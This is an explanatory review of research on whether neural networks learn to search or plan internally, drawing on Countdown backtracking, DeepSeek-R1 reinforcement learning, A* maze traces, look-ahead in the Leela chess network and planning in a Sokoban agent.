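# Can Language Models Learn to Search Internally? Backtracking, Look-Ahead and the Evidence for Learned Planning

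## What would count as a network searching by itself?

Learned search is a neural network's ability to work through several possible courses of action, compare them and choose one without a separate program directing it. Programmers have written search programs since the 1950s, and AlphaGo, the Go-playing system that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined such a program with neural networks. A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, normally runs without a search program and produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Researchers disagree about whether such a network can learn its own search procedure through training. Part of the disagreement is over words, because "search", "planning" and "look-ahead" name different abilities, and people often take evidence for one as evidence for another.

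### A small search, worked by hand

The number puzzle Countdown contains all the parts of a search. The solver gets a few numbers and a target, and has to combine the numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication or division until only the target is left. In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on written-out searches for solutions to these puzzles. In one of their examples, the target is 18 and the numbers are 74, 24, 36 and 44.

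A state consists of the numbers still in play. A move replaces two of them with the result of one operation, so every move leaves one number fewer. Four numbers form six pairs, and each pair allows four operations, which makes 24 possible first moves. Three numbers then allow 12 moves, and two numbers allow 4. The tree therefore has 24 × 12 × 4 = 1,152 paths, though many of them reach the same numbers in a different order. A fifth starting number would multiply the count by 40.

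Suppose the solver opens with 74 − 44 = 30, which leaves 24, 36 and 30. It then tries 30 − 24 = 6, which leaves 36 and 6. Those two numbers can make 42, 30, 216 or 6, but not 18, so this branch is a dead end. Backtracking means returning to an earlier state, here the one with 24, 36 and 30, and trying a different move. The move 36 − 24 = 12 leaves 30 and 12, and 30 − 12 = 18 solves the puzzle.

A solver with 1,152 paths can try them all. With larger puzzles, it needs a way to evaluate a state before reaching the end of a path. One rule that Gandhi and colleagues built into their example searches scores a state by the distance between the target and the sum of the remaining numbers. It gives a score of 24 both to the dead end (36 and 6, sum 42) and to the state one move from success (30 and 12, sum also 42). Rules of thumb like this, called heuristics, save a lot of work because the solver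 can skip branches that look poor. They are sometimes wrong, and backtracking lets the solver recover from a wrong guess.

### Search from outside the network

In AlphaGo and its successors, people wrote the search. The program calls the network for suggestions and evaluations and does the rest itself, an arrangement known as external search. The method is Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which spends more effort on moves that look promising. In AlphaZero, the successor that also plays chess, each round starts at the current position and walks down the tree of possible continuations. At every point the program takes the move with the highest value of

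Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the average result of earlier rounds that went through the move, P is the probability the network gives the move at first glance, N counts visits to the position, n counts visits to the move, and c is a constant. When the walk reaches a new position, the network estimates who is winning, and the program feeds that estimate back into the averages along the path. The second term shrinks as n grows, so a neglected move eventually gets its turn. After many rounds the program plays the move it has visited most.

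The network provides the judgement, while the program builds the tree, records which branches it has tried, and applies the rule for going back. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine, has the same design. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies Leela's network without the program, and the network still plays strong chess. Its strength might come from heuristics, such as a preference for knight moves that attack two pieces at once, or it might have learned during training to do some of the search itself.

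### Two places where a network could search

Training sets a network's weights, which then stay fixed. The weights store a procedure, which the network carries out on each input by computing numbers called activations. A network has learned to search if its weights produce a search when it is given a new puzzle. Trial and error during training does not count as this kind of search, and neither does recalling a memorised answer.

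A language model could run the procedure in its chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before its answer. Every token it writes becomes input for the tokens that follow, so a line such as "36 and 6 cannot make 18, go back" records a dead end that the model can use in later steps. A longer text also allows more steps to build on one another.

Search could also happen within a forward pass, a single run of the network from input to output that yields one token. Each layer can run many calculations in parallel and use what earlier layers computed, but the fixed number of layers limits how many dependent steps fit into one pass. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a 2024 lecture at Harvard, Yann LeCun, then at Meta, counted this constant number of computational steps among the basic weaknesses of language models.

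Writing the steps down makes a large difference even when no search is involved. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, and told them which numbers to look up and add. Even models as large as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reliably handle more than six numbers when they had to answer at once. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in text first, handled more than 100, and GPT-5 handled 2,176. Because the researchers supplied the plan, they tested how many steps a model could carry out, but not whether it could have found those steps itself.

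### Look-ahead, planning and search

A network looks ahead when it uses information about future steps to decide the present one, and it can do this with a single line of steps. A network that opens the example puzzle with 74 − 44 because 30 − 12 = 18 comes later in that line is looking ahead, even if its activations represent no other line. To search, a network must generate several candidate lines, evaluate them and choose between them. Jenner and colleagues make the same distinction. They claim that Leela's network looks ahead and state that they did not test whether it compares different lines.

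Researchers in reinforcement learning (RL), where a system learns from rewards for its own attempts, used to reserve the word "planning" for systems with an explicit world model, a component that predicts what each action will lead to. MuZero, another descendant of AlphaGo, runs MCTS on a model of this kind. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban without such a component, so it uses a broader definition. Under this definition, a network plans if it forms plans (possible sequences of future actions), it evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and the plans influence what it does.

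All three conditions are needed. A network could internally predict its own next moves without evaluating whether they lead to a good outcome, which would meet only the condition of forming plans. It could also form and evaluate a plan but still choose its actual move by a simple reflex.

Planning and search overlap but differ. A system that drafts one sequence, finds a fault and repairs it has planned, but it has hardly searched unless it compared alternative sequences. Backtracking is narrower than either, since a search can follow many sequences at once instead. That suits the parallel computation of a forward pass better than going back and starting again.

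### Two older doubts about next-token prediction

LeCun's best-known objection is that errors compound as an answer gets longer. If any one token has probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1%, 100 steps all succeed about 37% of the time (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond Exponential Decay*). For 1,000 steps, the figure is about 0.004%. On his slide, LeCun calls the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". The redesign he proposes is a system that uses a world model to search over sequences of actions, by MCTS or some other method.

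The algebra is right. Miranda (2026) lists its assumptions in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*: the error rate is the same at every step, errors are independent, and no error is repaired.

Sinha and colleagues tested the assumption that the error rate is constant and found that it can rise after earlier mistakes. When they planted mistakes in a model's earlier answers, its later answers grew less accurate. This also happened in larger models, but not in models trained to reason in text before answering. Arbuzov and colleagues also dispute a uniform error rate, arguing that only 5% to 10% of tokens carry most of the risk. They based their error model on other people's results and have not fitted it to data.

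The assumption about repair is the one that matters for search. Miranda suggests a model with two states, on track and off track, and some chance of getting back on track. If, for example, the model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step and a 20% chance of recovering at each step after that, the probability of being on track levels off at 0.20 / (0.01 + 0.20), or about 95%, however long the text runs. This probability is the right measure for a puzzle like Countdown, where a wrong turn does no harm if the solver notices it and goes back.

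In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) describe a system that solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, with enough disks to require more than a million moves, and made no mistakes. For each move, the system asked a language model repeatedly until one answer led the others by a set number of votes. If a single answer is right with probability p and has one rival, requiring a lead of k votes picks the right answer with probability 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ). At a 1% error rate and a lead of four votes, that leaves roughly one error in a hundred million moves. The result refutes the idea that errors must compound, but because people wrote the program that splits the task and counts the votes, it is not evidence about whether a model can learn to correct itself.

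Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, point out that LeCun's argument concerns text generation, and that a program that checks each step and backtracks might still extract a good plan from the model. They worry instead that the model may never learn such a plan in training. Standard training uses teacher forcing, in which the model predicts each token of a correct answer given all the earlier correct tokens.

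In Countdown, for example, once the training text has revealed that 30 and 12 are left, the last step is easy to learn without any look-ahead. Bachmann and Nagarajan call such a shortcut a Clever Hans cheat, after the horse that seemed to do sums but was reading its trainer's body language. Only the opening move, 74 − 44, still requires the model to know where the calculation leads. Learning it from that one token is hard because training gives no credit for partial progress. If the hidden calculation has l parts and each part could be any of C candidate operations, training has to find one combination out of Cˡ.

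In their own path-finding test, the models did no better than guessing, though Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, have since trained small networks to look up to three steps ahead on a similar task. As a remedy, Gandhi and colleagues tried changing the training text to include dead ends and backtracking.

### How researchers look for search in activations

A reader can see whether a chain of thought compares alternatives, but researchers need tools to interpret activations, which are long lists of numbers.

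A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one fact from a network's activations. The simplest kind scores each possible answer with a weighted sum of the activations and picks the answer with the highest score. Bush and colleagues applied a probe of this kind to each square of the Sokoban board. From 32 activations, it predicted whether the agent would later step onto the square and, if so, from which of four directions. They kept the probe small because a large one might compute the answer itself. For the same reason, they trained comparison probes on the raw board, while Jenner and colleagues trained theirs on a copy of Leela's network with random weights. If a comparison probe is just as accurate, the accuracy comes from the probe rather than from anything the network has learned.

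A probe that passes these checks shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it, since it may be a by-product that no later layer uses. In a nine-layer version of the Sokoban agent, Bush and colleagues could read the planned box movements slightly better at layer 8 than at layer 6. But when they altered the activations to change those plans, they steered the agent far more often at layer 6. They suggest that several layers hold the plan while only one revises it.

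Activation patching directly tests whether a network uses the information it holds. Jenner and colleagues ran Leela's network on a chess position and on a "corrupted" copy with one small change, such as a missing piece. They then reran the original position, replacing the activations at one square and one layer with those from the corrupted run. If the probability the network assigns to the right move drops sharply, the replaced activations held information the network used. The corruption has to be chosen carefully because a drastic change disturbs everything. They therefore looked for changes that altered the network's top move but had little effect on a weaker network, which presumably relies more on heuristics.

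Ablation is a cruder method, in which the researcher sets part of the computation to zero and sees what is lost. It can show that a part is necessary, but the zeros may also put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use, where almost anything might break. To guard against this, Jenner and colleagues compared two ablations. In one, they cut a single connection that carries information from the square of a later move to the square of the present one. In the other, they cut the 4,095 other connections in the same component. Cutting the single connection did more damage than cutting all the others.

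Results of this kind can show that a network looks ahead. To show that it searches within a forward pass, researchers would have to find at least two competing sequences of future steps in its activations, find an evaluation attached to each, and show that changing an evaluation changes which sequence the network follows.

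## Can a language model learn to search in the text it writes?

Ordinary training text contains few examples of written search, because proofs and worked solutions usually show only the route that succeeded. For *Stream of Search*, Gandhi and colleagues therefore had programs solve Countdown puzzles and record every step.

### Turning a search tree into text

Each line of such a record describes one operation. Some lines state the target, the numbers left and the moves made so far. Others try a move and label the resulting state, and a line such as "Moving to Node #0,4" marks a jump to another branch. For the puzzle with 74, 24, 36 and 44 and the target 18, one sample record lists five opening moves and five continuations of each before it returns to the state with 30 and 12 and finishes with 30 − 12 = 18. The program wrote down 30 intermediate states to find a three-move answer. A clean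 solution needs only 74 + 24 = 98, 36 + 44 = 80 and 98 − 80 = 18.

The researchers wrote out the states, the order of exploration, the backtracking and the check for success. They left out the decisions to discard weak branches and the scores that guided the search. They expected the model to form its own internal version of these, which later training could improve. A model trained on these records therefore writes down the candidates and the returns to earlier states, but it has to use its activations to judge how promising each state is.

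The records came from 12 search strategies. Two were depth-first, following one branch to its end before going back. The other ten were breadth-first, advancing level by level and keeping only the best one, two, three, four or five states each time, depending on the strategy. Half of each type used the sum heuristic from the worked example, and the other half compared the same sum with the nearest factor of the target. The programs produced 500,000 records, of which 57% reached the target. The researchers kept the failures in the training data.

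They trained a model with 250 million parameters from scratch on these records, and an identical model on clean solutions to all 500,000 puzzles. On new puzzles, the model trained on searches solved 51.27% and the other solved 25.73%, even though the second model had seen many more correct solutions. The searching model did slightly worse than the average of the programs it had learned from, but it also had to do its own arithmetic and made about two arithmetic mistakes per record. The states it visited did not closely match those of any single strategy.

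Gandhi and colleagues then trained one version of the model further on its own correct records and another by RL with a reward for correct and short searches. Each method added about five or six percentage points. The improved models also solved about 36% of a set of training puzzles left unsolved when the data was made. This is limited evidence of discovery, because each puzzle had been tried with only one of the 12 strategies and another might have solved it. The models solved about 4% of the puzzles that none of the 12 strategies solved.

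Clean solutions are still useful once a model can search. In *Guided Stream of Search*, Moon, Park and Song (2024) took the model's failed searches, replaced a wrong move with the right one, deleted what followed and let the model continue. Training on the successful results raised accuracy by 13% over the original model, and adding RL brought the gain to 20%.

### Backtracking against repeated attempts

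The comparison in *Stream of Search* was uneven because the searching model could write up to 4,096 tokens, while the model trained on clean solutions gave one short answer. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) gave both kinds of model the same amount of computation. The model trained on clean solutions used its share to make many independent attempts, with some randomness so that they differed, and a puzzle counted as solved if any attempt was right. Long texts need much more computation than short ones in this comparison because each new token draws on all the earlier ones, so the total grows with the square of the length.

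Independent attempts did better than backtracking on Countdown at every compute budget, but backtracking did better on hard Sudoku grids. Qin and colleagues attribute this largely to search depth. A Countdown puzzle with four numbers ends after three moves, whereas a Sudoku grid with about 20 digits filled in leaves about 60 to find. A fresh attempt has to get all of them right, while a model that backtracks can keep the part that was correct.

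They propose two causes for the loss on Countdown. One is that the model copied the depth-first program that produced its training data, including its inefficiencies. The model tended to make many mistakes on the puzzles where the program also made many, and enlarging it from 3 million to 144 million parameters did not help. The model trained on clean solutions was free to find its own method, and it solved most of the puzzles it could solve in fewer than ten attempts. Training the backtracking model on a mixture of 32 strategies helped, but not enough to outperform the model trained on clean solutions.

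The other proposed cause is that writing out every step made the model less likely to work anything out internally. When the researchers removed one intermediate step from each training record, the backtracking model caught up with the independent attempts. At least on this puzzle, then, backtracking worked best when the model did some of the computation in the forward pass instead of writing it all out.

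Picking the best of many attempts also requires an external checker that can recognise a correct answer, whereas the backtracking model has to check for success itself. Such a checker is easy to build for Countdown and Sudoku, but not for most questions people ask a language model. Picking the best attempt is a simple form of external search, because the model generates the candidates and the checker evaluates them and chooses one.

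Qin and colleagues tried RL only on Countdown. It raised the backtracking model's score to nearly 70%, well above the 57% achieved by the program the model had learned from, and about level with what independent attempts had achieved before RL. The model's searches also became less like the program's. RL made the model trained on clean solutions much better at getting the answer on the first attempt, but its attempts grew so alike that making more of them no longer helped much.

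### Reinforcement learning without a search program

All these models were trained on search records, or clean solutions extracted from them, before RL began. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) showed that a large model can do without this preparation. The company took DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model trained to predict text, and trained it with RL on problems in mathematics, coding and logic. An automatic checker rewarded correct final answers and the required layout, regardless of the content of the reasoning.

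For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, and the training method scored each one against the group:

A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

where r is the reward for that answer. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each right answer then scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the tokens in answers with positive scores more likely and those in the others less likely. A sentence that abandons a bad approach therefore becomes more common if it tends to appear in answers that end well, although nobody rewards backtracking as such.

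The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Its answers grew longer and increasingly included checks and alternative approaches. At one stage of training, the word "wait" suddenly became more frequent. In a sample from that period, the model stops partway through an equation and starts again from the original problem.

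This training used no search program. The result does not show that the search-like passages caused the improvement, because answer length and much else changed at the same time. When the researchers doubled the maximum length late in training, accuracy and answer length both jumped.

DeepSeek's researchers also tried MCTS and listed it among their unsuccessful attempts. They divided answers into steps and used a second network to score partial solutions, but this network was hard to train. A text can also continue in far more ways than a chess position, and when they limited the number of continuations, the search tended to settle on mediocre solutions. MCTS could improve individual answers, but they could not get it to improve the model over repeated rounds of training, the way it had improved AlphaGo's successors. Others have continued to combine MCTS with RL. In *DeepSearch*, Wu, Xuan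 and colleagues (2025) put MCTS into the RL training itself, arguing that ordinary training explores too few lines of reasoning and eventually stops improving the model.

### Why some models improve and others do not

RL can strengthen only what a model already does at least occasionally. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) used this to explain why two models of about 3 billion parameters, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, improved by different amounts on Countdown. Both began with low scores, but after identical RL training, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

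The researchers looked for four habits in the models' texts:

- Verification: checking a result against what the puzzle requires.
- Backtracking: dropping an approach that has failed and trying another.
- Subgoal setting: aiming for a useful intermediate result.
- Backward chaining: working from the target back to the given numbers.

Qwen showed all four behaviors more often than Llama before RL began. Its scores rose as verification and backtracking became more frequent, while Llama showed little of either throughout. Later in training, Qwen stopped writing evaluations such as "too high" and wrote one combination after another until it found one that worked.

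To test whether the habits mattered, the researchers gave Llama a little extra training before RL, a step they call priming. The examples, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, showed backtracking alone or with other habits. Llama then improved about as much as Qwen during RL. When the examples contained all four habits, RL strengthened backtracking and verification and weakened the other two.

To test whether priming worked only because it taught Llama to write longer answers, the researchers used examples with empty reasoning and others with meaningless filler of the same length in its place. Llama's score stayed at roughly 30% to 35% in both cases. Examples that displayed the habits but reached wrong solutions worked as well as correct ones.

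Their last experiment changed Llama's general training instead of showing it Countdown examples. They sorted mathematical web pages by whether they contained the habits, then had a larger Qwen model rewrite both groups as questions, reasoning and answers. Llama trained on the pages with the habits later matched Qwen on Countdown. Llama trained on the other pages improved little, so the rewriting alone does not explain the gain.

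These experiments are better evidence of cause than DeepSeek's result, because the researchers changed the habits and left the RL unchanged. They show that adding the habits can be enough to make RL work, but not that all four are needed or that no other preparation would do. Every successful set of priming examples included backtracking, so we don't know whether verification would have been enough without it. Both models that went through RL were small, and trying alternatives obviously helps with this puzzle. General mathematical training removed the need for Countdown examples, but the researchers still tested on Countdown.

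### Does the meaning of the text matter?

Gandhi and colleagues identified habits by having another language model classify the text, but a sentence that reads like backtracking might improve the answer for a different reason. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University has pressed this objection hardest. In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should stop treating such text as a record of thinking, and they criticise both *Cognitive Behaviors* and the work of Qin and colleagues for doing so. They think the extra text may just make a correct answer more likely, whatever it appears to mean to a human reader.

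Their main evidence comes from mazes, where a program can check every line of a model's reasoning. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, generated training text with A*, a standard search algorithm. A* repeatedly explores the square with the lowest value of

f = g + h

where g is the number of steps from the start and h is the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal, ignoring walls. The record, or trace, lists each square when A* discovers it and again when A* explores it.

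The researchers trained models with about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each 30 by 30 squares. One model was trained only on the solutions, and another on each maze's A* trace followed by its solution. A third was trained with the traces swapped between mazes, so that each correct solution followed a search of an unrelated maze. The researchers repeated the comparison between correct and swapped traces on mazes that can contain loops, then trained the models with RL that rewarded correct solutions.

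| Training text | Mazes without loops | After RL | Mazes that can contain loops | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions only | 10.0% | – | – | – |
| Correct traces | 79.9% | 89.6% | 56.2% | 89.1% |
| Swapped traces | 83.3% | 99.5% | 89.1% | 98.5% |

Models trained on the swapped traces did better than those trained on correct ones, even though the swapped traces contained no information about the maze to be solved. In a smaller experiment that varied the mix of the two kinds, accuracy was high at both extremes and lower in between. Valmeekam and colleagues infer that a consistent pattern matters more than a meaningful one. RL did not reliably make the traces more accurate. On mazes with loops, it raised the share of mazes solved from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of those solutions that followed a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

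These results refute the assumption that intermediate text helps only when its content is right. They do not show that the content never matters, and Valmeekam and colleagues do not claim this. When their model trained on correct traces solved a maze without loops, its trace was valid 97.7% of the time, even though a single illegal step made a trace invalid. The model had evidently learned to reproduce A* closely on familiar mazes, and its traces could still have been useful to it even though another model succeeded without doing so. However, the skill was fragile. In a model trained on fewer mazes and tested on longer searches than it had seen, only about half of the correct solutions had valid traces.

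Another reply comes from Countdown, where the search record includes the solution. The *Stream of Search* model gets credit only if it writes a complete path to the target, and each calculation on that path uses numbers from earlier lines. The model solved 72.8% of a large set of training puzzles when Moon and colleagues supplied the first correct move, and 92.1% when they supplied two. It could benefit from these hints only by using the numbers in them.

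The empty-text controls in *Cognitive Behaviors* are a weaker reply than they seem, because blank filler is very different from a swapped trace, which has the right vocabulary and structure. Even the wrong solutions used for priming were about the correct puzzle. A more direct test would prime Llama with reasoning swapped between puzzles. Researchers have no equivalent of the A* checker for a model like DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length in ordinary language. The word "wait" alone is poor evidence that the model has returned to an earlier state and compared alternatives.

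### What a transformer can provably learn

Experiments on particular models cannot establish what the architecture allows. Language models are transformers, networks whose layers use attention to combine information from different positions in a text. In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, Ma and Sojoudi (2026) studied depth-first search on graphs made of points joined by one-way links, with loops and dead ends. The model receives a list of the links and writes the points it visits in order until it reaches the target.

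They prove that two layers are enough. The first layer labels each point in the text with the point written just before it, so the second layer can use where each link begins and how the search reached each point. In the second layer, one component gives a high score to every point that can be reached directly from the current one and cancels the score of any already visited. Another gives a lower score to the point from which the search first reached the current one. The model writes the point with the highest score, so it moves to an unvisited point if it can reach one directly and otherwise backtracks.

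To do this for N points, a single layer needs a size that grows at least as fast as N², where size is the number of attention components times their width times their numerical precision. With two layers, a size proportional to N log N is enough.

Further layers can add look-ahead. With k layers, where k is at least 3, a transformer can prefer a next point that leads to the target within

L = 1 + 2^(k−3)

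steps. Five layers give a horizon of 5 steps, and ten layers give 129. This is a result about what suitable weights could do, and Ma and Sojoudi do not prove that training would find them.

Their proof about learning covers the two-layer version under restrictive conditions. They fix the first layer and part of the second, choose the starting values, and train on one small network of points relabelled in every possible way. The model then learns to make valid depth-first moves on any network with the same number of points, and its error shrinks towards zero as training continues. They checked the proofs in Lean, a language for computer-verified mathematics. In experiments with 16 points, the error fell at the predicted rates.

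In this model, the content of the text guides the search, a role that Kambhampati's group doubts such text plays. The second layer uses the trace to determine which points the search has visited and where to return, so a trace from another network would cause it to make mistakes. The procedure is simpler than most useful searches, because depth-first search takes any unvisited branch without judging how promising it is. Ma and Sojoudi note that large trained models appear to search approximately and use heuristics, which their theory does not yet cover.

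## Do chess and Sokoban networks look ahead in their hidden computation?

In chess and Sokoban, a program can work out the right sequence of moves, so researchers know which future moves to look for in a network's activations. Of the two networks they have studied most closely, Leela's chess network learned to predict the results of an external search, while the Sokoban network learned only from rewards.

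### Future moves in Leela's activations

Leela's policy network, the part that proposes moves, turns a chess position into a probability for every legal move in one forward pass. Even without MCTS, it has a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. It is a 15-layer transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a language model treats a token. Every square has its own list of activations, and attention carries information between squares. The network scores a move from the final activations on just two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one where it lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network would also store information about future moves in the activations on those moves' squares.

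Many positions need no look-ahead, so Jenner and colleagues looked for ones that probably do. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a known best continuation. They kept only the puzzles that Leela solved and a smaller version of it did not, which left about 22,500. In one of these, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. They count each player's turn as a move, so the rook's move is the third.

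They used activation patching to test whether a square like h4 affects the choice of the first move. They measured the effect on the log odds of the right move, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is its probability. In layer 10, patching the third move's target square lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to cut the right move's probability from 50% to 13%. The square altered in the corrupted position and the first move's target also matter, for obvious reasons. Among the remaining 61 squares, the one with the largest effect in each puzzle lowered the log odds by 0.55 on average, enough to cut the probability from 50% to 37%.

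One attention head, a component that moves information between squares, often links the third move's target square to the first's. Cutting this connection lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Other heads link squares that a particular piece, such as a knight, could move between. In puzzles with longer solutions, the researchers stopped the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information out of the third move's square. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases, which suggests that the network also uses the consequences of the third move.

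Finally, a probe identified the third move's target square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a network with random weights. Together, these results are good evidence of look-ahead on the selected puzzles, which make up only 2.5% of the original collection. In an online post about the work, Jenner and colleagues report that the same mechanisms seem much rarer in random positions.

### Look-ahead or a memorised pattern?

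A 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, offers a simpler explanation. A network could learn from many examples that a knight sacrifice on g6 tends to work when the king is on h8 and a rook can reach h4. That pattern depends on h4 being available, so patching the square would hurt the network's play even if the network never worked through the sequence of moves. The two explanations should differ in unfamiliar positions, where a general look-ahead procedure would still work but learned patterns might fail.

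The post tested Leela's network on 1,895 composed chess problems, each with a single winning move. The network chose the right first move in slightly more than half of them. It also estimates the chance of winning, which should be high if it has found a forced mate. But in the mating problems it solved, its average estimate was only about 40%, compared with about 30% in those it failed. Longer mates were no harder for it than short ones.

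Jenner replied that the problems were probably too hard, so the network often picked a natural-looking first move without having found the reason for it. His team had tried to exclude such cases by discarding puzzles that a weaker network could solve. He agreed that look-ahead might account for only a small part of Leela's strength. He places Leela somewhere on a continuum between a table of memorised positions and a search with no heuristics. On that view, the important question is how widely the network reuses the same mechanism.

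*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the head linking the third move to the first also responds to the fifth and seventh moves, mainly when the opponent captures a piece on the square it has just moved to and the player then moves to a different square. The head responds to this pattern wherever it occurs in the line, but plays a weaker role in other kinds of puzzle. Probes could detect the seventh move, but with low accuracy. Cruz concedes that these experiments cannot settle whether the network is planning or matching sophisticated patterns.

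### Does Leela compare different lines?

Cruz also selected 609 puzzles in which Leela gave two first moves roughly equal probability. Patching the square of the third move in one line of play often raised the probability of the other line's first move. This is the strongest sign of search in Leela's network, because it suggests that the network represents two lines and that they compete. However, Cruz did not find a separate evaluation of each line, and damaging part of a memorised pattern could also make the other move more probable.

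In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke a newer Leela network's computation down into features, many with a recognisable meaning such as "squares this bishop can reach", and traced which ones affected each candidate move. The pathways for different moves ran largely in parallel, partly because the network is designed to score each move from its start and end squares. Parallel pathways do not show that the network compares sequences of moves.

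In one position studied by Lin and colleagues, White can give checkmate at once by capturing on h7 with the queen, a move that a program searching one move ahead would find. The network gave that move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. The researchers traced this preference to features that gave too much weight to defence around a pawn on g2.

### When the network finds the right move and drops it

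Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, examined such failures in the network that Jenner and colleagues studied. At each layer, they read off the move the network would choose if the later layers contributed nothing. In many puzzles, the right move ranked first at an intermediate layer, but the final output was a different move.

They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and repeated the look-ahead experiments on them. The third move's square still had an unusually large effect, and the connection from it to the first move's square still mattered. A probe identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. So the look-ahead mechanism was still working, but the network's final choice of move did not follow it.

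About 87% of the forgotten solutions involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. Its later layers gave increasing weight to safety. To test whether this caused the failures, Sandmann and colleagues steered the network by changing the activations just before the last layer so that it put less weight on the opponent's threats. The steered network recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it gained 519 solutions and lost 129. It also solved about a third of the puzzles that the original network had not solved at any layer, so part of the gain probably came from generally bolder play.

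The network's training might have taught it to reject these sacrifices. Leela's training games come from MCTS guided by a Leela network, and the policy network learns to match the search by minimising

loss = −Σ π(m) · ln p(m)

where π(m) is the share of the search's visits that went to move m, p(m) is the probability the network gives it, and the sum covers all legal moves. Sandmann and colleagues ran the same search on the forgotten puzzles, and it gave the right move 93.1% of its visits on average. The training target would therefore have favoured the sacrifice. They suggest that the network's caution is sensible in ordinary games and carries over to rare positions where it is wrong.

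This training also limits what we can conclude from Leela about learned search. In *Stream of Search*, the model learned from records of every branch and dead end. Leela's network received only each move's final share of the search's visits, so it had to develop its own way of anticipating later moves. But an external search had already found the good moves it imitated. Leela is evidence that a network can compress some of the results of search into a single pass, but not that it would have learned to look ahead without a search program to learn from.

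### Learning Sokoban from rewards alone

A Sokoban player must push four boxes onto four targets but cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) used reinforcement learning to train a network called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM) to play the game, without giving it a search program or a world model. In the version that later researchers studied most, the network runs its three layers three times before each action, feeding the output of the last layer back into the first. Its memory also carries over from one action to the next.

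Guez and colleagues looked for evidence of planning in their network's behaviour. The network learned from relatively little data, handled new levels, and solved more of them when it had extra time at the start. Heuristics might produce the same behaviour, so Bush and colleagues looked for plans in the activations. Using probes, they found chains of predicted pushes leading from boxes to targets. When they made the agent wait for five steps, which gave the network 15 extra runs through its layers, the chains predicted its later actions more accurately.

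They then built levels with a short route and a long one, and altered the activations so that the probes would decode the long route as the plan. When they altered the last layer, the agent walked the long way in 98.8% of trials, and in separate levels it pushed a box the long way in 80.6%. Random changes of similar size had these effects in 27.8% and 4.1% of trials, respectively. The plans therefore influence behaviour. The evidence that the network also evaluates them was weaker, consisting mainly of examples where the plan switched from a blocked route to a workable one.

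These levels were simple and made for the experiment. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports similar changes on difficult standard levels, which redirected a box in 49.3% of cases. The figure rose to 82.5% when the researchers counted a success in any direction that did not obviously ruin the level. Changing the agent's own planned path had much less effect, which suggests that the plan consists mainly of routes for the boxes. Their probe predicted box movements 50 steps ahead with at least 90% accuracy.

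The agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although each step slightly reduces its reward. Most of these circles begin in the first five steps, when its plan is still poor, and the plan improves faster during them than at other times. When the researchers made the agent wait for six steps at the start, about 75% of the early circles disappeared. When they trained new versions with a smaller penalty for waiting than for moving, the agents replaced much of the circling with waiting. The network had apparently learned through RL to delay acting until it had a better plan.

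A Sokoban network's plan develops over several actions. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) reports that a four-layer network starts with more complete plans than a two-layer one, but the two-layer network catches up over the next few actions. Unlike the chess network Leela, which has to fit its look-ahead into one forward pass, a Sokoban network can continue its computation from one pass to the next.

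### How the Sokoban network builds a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism from the network's weights. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid with one activation for every square of the board. The researchers found that 59 of the 96 channels store planned routes and named these path channels. In a "box right" channel, for instance, a high value on a square means the network plans to push a box on that square to the right.

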